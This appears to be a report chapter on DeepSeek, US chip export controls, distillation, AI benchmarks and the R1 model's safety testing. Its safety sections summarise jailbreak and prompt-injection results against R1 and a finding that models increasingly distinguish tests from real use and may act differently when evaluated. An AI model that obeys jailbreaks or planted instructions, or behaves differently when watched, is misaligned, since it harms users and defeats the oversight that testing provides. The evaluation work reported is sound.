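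The claim about scarcity has some technical support. DeepSeek wrote software that let its H800s keep calculating while they exchanged data over their slower links. But most of V3's other savings, such as using only part of the network for each token, would appeal to any company trying to limit its spending. Even if scarcity made the engineers more efficient, they might have built a better model with the same skills and more chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the chip ban, not money.

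Amodei denied that DeepSeek had beaten the normal trend. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was about a factor of two behind the American models of a year earlier, so a cost about eight times lower than theirs would be unremarkable. V3's cost of $5.6 million fits that estimate if those models cost about $45 million, and he said that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions. He described V3 (not R1) as close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older.

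The result depends heavily on his guess of fourfold a year. His own team's 2020 estimate was 1.68-fold, and at that rate V3 would look like a real leap. A rate nearer four is plausible, because he thought progress had sped up since then and the older figure left out gains from better hardware. But he was estimating both the trend and DeepSeek's place on it.

He thought R1 itself was less impressive than V3. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, and any company with a good base model could briefly catch up. He expected this to end as companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars or more on this training.

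His main argument for the controls was about how many chips China could get. He expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and thought building it would take millions of chips. He argued that the controls were meant to keep China from getting that many, so a Chinese company having tens of thousands was not evidence that they had failed. He thought smugglers might be able to hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but could hardly hide a hundred billion dollars' worth.

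Amodei had a commercial interest in export controls, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and would benefit if DeepSeek had fewer chips. Brookings disclosed donations from Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, and said the donations had not influenced the essay. These companies sell technology abroad but also compete with Chinese firms, so it is harder to tell whether they would benefit from the controls.

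### How many chips China obtained

China has received about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, against 72% for the United States, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Chinese chips haven't made up the difference. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce roughly 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, and identifies export controls as a major reason Huawei has struggled to catch up. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. These findings support Amodei's claim that the controls could limit China's computing power.

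DeepSeek's experience supports the same conclusion. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had delayed its next major model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and had gone back to Nvidia's. When DeepSeek released V3.2 that December, it acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than the best closed models, and attributed this to using less computation in training.

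Renting chips abroad is the biggest gap in the controls. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report, reports that Chinese companies' remote access to foreign data centres amounts to about a million H100s in 2026 and could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A million H100s is twenty times what the abandoned diffusion rule would have let most countries import over three years. Brookings had identified this weakness. On these numbers, Chinese companies were renting the "millions of chips" that Amodei wanted to deny China. The Commerce Department moved to restrict such rentals only in November 2026.

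The amount of smuggling is harder to establish. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Since 2024, US officials have also been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. They suspect foreign companies of diverting chips to China, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). The known cases are within the scale of smuggling that Amodei thought possible.

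The US government also loosened the controls. Trump approved sales of the H20 in August 2025, and in December he said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the proceeds. The H200 has the same computing power as the H100 and more memory. The strict, well-enforced controls that Amodei recommended were therefore never really in place.

### Distillation

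Chinese companies could also benefit from American chips indirectly, by training their own models on the answers of American models, a technique called distillation. DeepSeek showed how well distillation works when it used examples generated by R1 to make several of its much smaller models good at reasoning.

In January 2025, press reports suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on their models' output. DeepSeek later told its paper's reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It also said that V3's web data contained many answers written by OpenAI models, but that it had not added them on purpose. Lewis Tunstall, one of the reviewers, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure, but that other labs' attempts to replicate the work suggested DeepSeek's method was good enough without copying. That makes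 the denial believable, though DeepSeek has not published the training data that could confirm it.

Distillation is common elsewhere in China. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a republished Reuters investigation, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to improve an Alibaba model. Distillation is not illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' output to build competitors.

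A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. The documents can't show how much each factor contributed. If the official is right, chip controls alone won't fully work, because Chinese companies can train their models on answers produced with American companies' computation. But a company that depends on distillation needs someone else to build the stronger model first, and still needs chips to train and run its own.

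### The gap between Chinese and American models

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models by finding when a closed model on public sale first reached an open model's score. R1 was 130 days behind at its release. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier, but the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears.

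The lag is longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI's Barry, found in October 2026 that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The longer lag matters for export policy because cyberattacks were one of the Biden administration's reasons for wanting a delay.

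These comparisons are between open and closed models, not exactly between China and the United States. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, further behind than Kimi. Companies may also have stronger unreleased models, which could make the true gap larger or smaller.

Even a perfect measurement of the gap between American and Chinese models wouldn't settle the argument over export controls, because nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without the controls. A three-month gap fits Brookings' view that scarcity taught Chinese engineers to keep up, but it fits equally well with the view that they would have caught up or taken the lead if they could have bought all the chips they wanted. Rented chips, distillation and permitted sales all helped to narrow the gap, so its size is also weak evidence of what stricter controls would have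 done.

Comparing countries by their best models also leaves out how much AI each can run. A country with a tenth of the world's AI computing power may be able to train one excellent model, but it can run far fewer copies and experiments than a country with seven times as much. Amodei's case for the controls rested largely on that difference.

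## How capable and how dangerous AI was judged to be

Whether the United States needed chip controls or safety tests depended on how dangerous AI models were likely to become. In the last week of January 2025, researchers published two large assessments of AI. Humanity's Last Exam tested what models knew, and the first International AI Safety Report brought together the evidence on risk. DeepSeek had released R1 a few days earlier without publishing any safety tests.

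### Humanity's Last Exam

By 2024 the leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, a popular benchmark of exam questions, so it no longer showed how fast they were improving. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, set out to write a much harder exam. They offered $500,000 in prizes, as well as co-authorship of the resulting paper for anyone whose question they accepted. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees.

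Each question on the exam needed a short answer that a program could grade and that a quick web search would not find. One question is how many pairs of tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. About two-fifths of the questions are in mathematics.

Contributors had to try their questions on existing models before submitting them. A question with an exact answer went forward only if GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 all got it wrong. If it had no picture, o1-mini and o1-preview had to get it wrong too. For multiple-choice questions, the organisers allowed one model to answer correctly, since it might have done so by chance. About 13,000 questions passed, out of more than 70,000 attempts. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped to improve the better ones, and the exam launched with 3,000. Scale AI gives the later public total as 2,700, then 2,500 after the organisers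 acted on readers' corrections and removed questions with easily searchable answers.

The models also had to state how confident they were in each answer, from 0% to 100%. The organisers grouped answers by confidence and calculated a calibration error:

$$\sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,(\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b)^2}$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $N$ is the total number of answers, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of the group's answers that were right, and $\text{conf}_b$ is the group's average confidence. A model that is right 9% of the time but always 95% confident has an error of 86 points. The launch figures below come from Phan and colleagues. The figures for the final exam come from *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in *Nature*.

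| Model | Correct at launch | Calibration error at launch | Correct, final exam | Calibration error, final exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.3% | 92.5 | 2.7% | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3% | 88.9 | 4.1% | 84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.0% | 93.1 | 4.6% | 88 |
| o1 | 9.1% | 93.4 | 8.0% | 83 |
| R1 (text questions only) | 9.4% | 81.8 | 8.5% | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not yet released | | 21.6% | 72 |
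| GPT-5 | not yet released | | 25.3% | 50 |

R1's narrow lead over o1 means little, because contributors had removed questions that o1 could answer but had not screened them against R1, and R1 was tested only on the questions without pictures. The filtering also explains much of why every score was so low. The models' overconfidence is more worrying, because someone who relies on a model for expert advice needs to know when its answers are unreliable.

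Scores rose quickly. Fortune (2025) reported within three weeks of the launch that OpenAI's deep research, an agent built on o3, had scored 26.6%. Deep research could search the web, so its score isn't quite comparable with o1's 9.1%. Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. In July, xAI reported 50.7% for Grok 4 Heavy on the text questions, using search, code and several copies of the model at once. The forecast was about right for models with tools but too high for models without them. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 37.5% without tools that November.

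### Errors in the answer key

Researchers at FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for science, concluded in 2025 that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. The exam's organisers replied that experts who reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions disputed about 18% of the answers, or 25% if counting every answer that at least one reviewer disputed. They estimated that the figure for the whole public exam was 15.4%.

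Some of these errors got through because reviewers did not have to check a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. The filter probably increased the share of wrong answers, because when the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly counts as having failed, and the question passes. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong official answers and no model matched them, all 2,100 would have passed, making up 16% of the 13,000 questions that got through. On the organisers' own estimate, even a perfect model might score only about 85%.

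### What the exam can show about danger

The organisers banned open-ended questions and questions about weapons of mass destruction. They also warned that a high score would not by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own. The exam does not measure the ability to carry out many steps and to notice and fix mistakes along the way, which a cyberattack or a biological weapon would require.

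Low scores were not reassuring either, because the exam left out whatever the models already knew and whatever a quick search would find, which may be what an attacker without training needs most. For policy, the exam was mainly useful for showing how fast models were gaining expert knowledge, and so roughly how long governments had to prepare.

### The first International AI Safety Report

The report that grew out of the Bletchley summit gave governments evidence about AI's dangers. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group of 96 experts behind it, which included nominees from 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. The writers controlled the content, and their job was to summarise the science without recommending policies. The report covered "general-purpose AI", which can do many kinds of task.

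The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) sorts the risks into malicious use, such as fraud, cyberattacks and biological weapons; malfunctions, such as bias and loss of control; and systemic risks, such as unemployment and dependence on a few companies. On three of the gravest, the experts' findings were mixed:

- **Cyberattacks.** Models could do simple and moderately difficult hacking tasks, and state-backed groups were exploring how to use them. The experts could not tell whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.
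- **Biological weapons.** In some tests, a model produced better plans than human experts who had internet access. OpenAI had raised its rating of the biological risk from its best model from low to medium. But building a weapon still took a great deal of skill and equipment, and much of the relevant research was secret.
- **Loss of control.** This means AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The experts broadly agreed that existing models could not do this. For the next several years, some thought it implausible and some thought it likely. Others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to need attention.

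Some of the experts thought the worst dangers were decades away, while others expected severe ones within a few years. They agreed that every technical method for reducing the risks had limitations. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) had stated more bluntly that no existing technique could give a quantitative guarantee that an advanced model was safe.

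The most thorough survey of the evidence was partly out of date when it appeared, because the group stopped writing on 5 December 2024 and OpenAI announced o3 fifteen days later. Bengio added a note saying that o3 had made a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test, which many experts, including him, had thought out of reach until recently. He asked readers to keep in mind that AI had become more capable since the group finished its assessment.

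### The evidence dilemma

Bengio's group called the problem facing governments an "evidence dilemma". If governments act on limited evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, a sudden jump in AI capability may leave them unprepared, or make it too late to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work.

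Opponents of early rules had serious arguments. In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed a bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models guard against catastrophic harm. He argued that a law aimed only at large models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. DeepSeek's V3 soon gave his argument some support, since its training used far less computing power than Biden's reporting threshold. JD Vance, Trump's vice president, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

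These objections are much stronger against bans and costly rules than against a requirement to test models and report the results. Testing and reporting cost little compared with training a leading model, and they produce the missing evidence. The government can also drop the requirement if the tests keep finding nothing.

A government can repeal an unnecessary testing rule, though perhaps slowly, but nobody can recall a dangerous model's weights once they are published. The evidence of January 2025 was therefore strong enough to justify testing the most capable models before release, but too weak to justify a general ban on releasing weights.

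### What later evidence settled

The answer on cyberattacks is now much clearer. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so a real company might have stopped them. The task was still harder than the simple and moderately difficult ones of two years earlier.

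Evidence on biological weapons has also become more concerning, but less decisively. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent that July. Being unable to rule out a danger is weaker evidence than demonstrating it, but a direct demonstration would be difficult and dangerous.

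Loss of control remains the most disputed of the three. The 2026 report judged that existing models still lacked the necessary abilities but were getting better at working on their own. It also found that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. A model that can tell the difference may behave differently in tests than elsewhere, so more testing doesn't automatically produce better evidence.

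On cyberattacks, the experts who had expected severe dangers within a few years were closer to the truth than those who thought those dangers were decades away. This supports preparing early, though it doesn't show that any particular rule from 2023 or 2024 would have helped.

### DeepSeek's own tests of R1

The paper that DeepSeek published with R1 in January 2025 reported no safety tests. It mentioned safety training, which made R1 do worse than V3 on a set of Chinese factual questions, mainly because R1 refused to answer some of them. DeepSeek added a long safety section to the version that appeared in Nature that September, and Scientific American reported that the company had added safety details in response to reviewers. By then people had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, 10.9 million times.

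DeepSeek tested R1 with and without the filter it uses in its own online service. The filter compares each user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to V3, which checks it against written safety standards, and the service can then withdraw the answer. The downloadable weights do not include this filter.

The public test HarmBench measures whether a model avoids harmful answers. DeepSeek also wrote 1,120 questions of its own, half in Chinese and half in English, and had GPT-4o judge the answers. It then combined these questions with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give an answer that it was trained to refuse. The results are in *DeepSeek-R1*:

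| Test | R1 with filter | R1 without filter | o1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench: safe answers | 89.3% | 35.0% | 84.0% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek's questions: unsafe answers | 8.5% | 25.2% | 9.0% | 10.7% | 13.8% |
| Those on illegal activity: unsafe answers | 6.6% | 28.9% | 12.3% | 14.1% | 14.5% |
| DeepSeek's questions with jailbreaks: unsafe answers | 4.3% | 85.9% | 12.1% | 26.2% | 29.7% |

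With the filter, R1 looks about as safe as its rivals. One drawback is that the service rejects more questions. It rejects 27.3% of DeepSeek's ordinary test questions, compared with 5.6% without the filter, and 87.3% of those with jailbreaks.

The figures for o1 and Claude include whatever filters their companies use, so comparing them with unfiltered R1 is a little unfair to DeepSeek as a developer. But it is the right comparison for judging whether the downloadable model is a concern. Alibaba's Qwen, also an open-weight model, gave far fewer unsafe answers than unfiltered R1, so open weights alone don't explain R1's results.

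DeepSeek attributed the poor HarmBench result to R1 often agreeing to reproduce copyrighted text, such as song lyrics. That can explain only part of the result. HarmBench has 400 text requests, 100 of which concern copyright. If DeepSeek used the full set, R1 without the filter failed about 260. Even if that included every copyright request, it also failed about 160 of the other 300.

DeepSeek's in-house results support the same conclusion. Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9% of the questions on illegal activity, such as terrorism, drugs and cybercrime, the worst result of the six models that DeepSeek compared. Copyright questions can't explain this, because DeepSeek counted intellectual property separately. The company wrote that R1 handles illegal activity "exceptionally well", but this is true only with the filter on.

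R1's visible reasoning lowered its safety score. When DeepSeek hid the reasoning and judged only the final answer, the unfiltered HarmBench score rose from 35.0% to 58.0%. In some cases, R1 evidently wrote out harmful material in its reasoning even though its final answer was acceptable. Readable reasoning helps outsiders check a model, but it can also give users harmful material that the final answer leaves out.

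DeepSeek described the unfiltered model's safety as moderate, based on a test in 50 languages where it scored about the same as GPT-4o. That rating is reasonable for direct questions but hard to reconcile with an 85.9% rate of unsafe answers under jailbreaks. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post on a Springer Nature site, calls the evaluation very thorough but objects that it is "all static testing", whereas real attackers adapt.

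### What outside testers found

Others had tested R1 long before DeepSeek published these results. On 31 January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that R1 had blocked none of the 50 HarmBench requests they tried with an automated jailbreak. R1 was about as easy to misuse as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a leading American open-weight model, against which the same attack succeeded 96% of the time. It was much easier to misuse than OpenAI's o1-preview, against which the attack succeeded 26% of the time.

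In February 2025, Dario Amodei said that R1 had done worse than any other model in Anthropic's tests of whether models would give out rare information about biological weapons. He also said he did not think DeepSeek's models were "literally dangerous" yet. Anthropic did not publish the tests, so the result is hard to check.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported on 30 September 2025 that R1-0528, an updated R1 from May, complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. The centre belongs to a department that promotes American AI abroad, so its findings call for some caution. But 94% is not far from DeepSeek's own figure of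 85.9%, and DeepSeek had no reason to make its model look bad.

These tests mostly measured whether R1 would refuse harmful requests, not whether its answers would help anyone do serious harm. A model can comply with a request for a weapon and still give useless instructions. R1's science scores were close to o1's, and in January 2025 there was limited evidence that o1 could help with biological weapons. R1 itself was therefore probably a small danger, and more worrying as a sign of how DeepSeek might release stronger models. DeepSeek again appeared to have done no safety testing before it released V3.2 in December 2025, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*.

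### The dispute over open weights

DeepSeek advised companies that run R1 to add a filter like its own, but someone who wants help with a crime will not add one. The model's refusals also offer little protection, because further training can remove them. The main safety question for an open-weight model is therefore what it can do, and its developer has to answer that before release.

Defenders of open weights say that secrecy is itself a risk. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the R1 paper, told Scientific American that unless developers share much of their process, it becomes "very hard to evaluate whether these systems pose risks or not". R1 partly supports his point, because outsiders could run the model on their own machines, study its reasoning and try to reproduce its training, none of which they could do with o1. But DeepSeek did not give R1's first users a safety evaluation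 along with the weights and training method.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in a July 2024 essay that open models would give more people the benefits of AI and ensure that "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". Meta had a commercial interest in weakening competitors with closed models, but the concern is fair. A university or small company that downloads a model doesn't depend on a supplier that can raise prices or withdraw access.

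The Biden administration had largely accepted these arguments. In a July 2024 report required by Executive Order 14110, the Commerce Department found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. That was a sensible answer to the evidence dilemma, but it depended on someone continuing to test the models and on the government acting before a dangerous one came out.

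There is little time for this. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. If that gap holds, by about the middle of 2027 anyone will be able to download a model that hacks as well as GPT-6.2 Astra, and no company will be able to refuse their requests.
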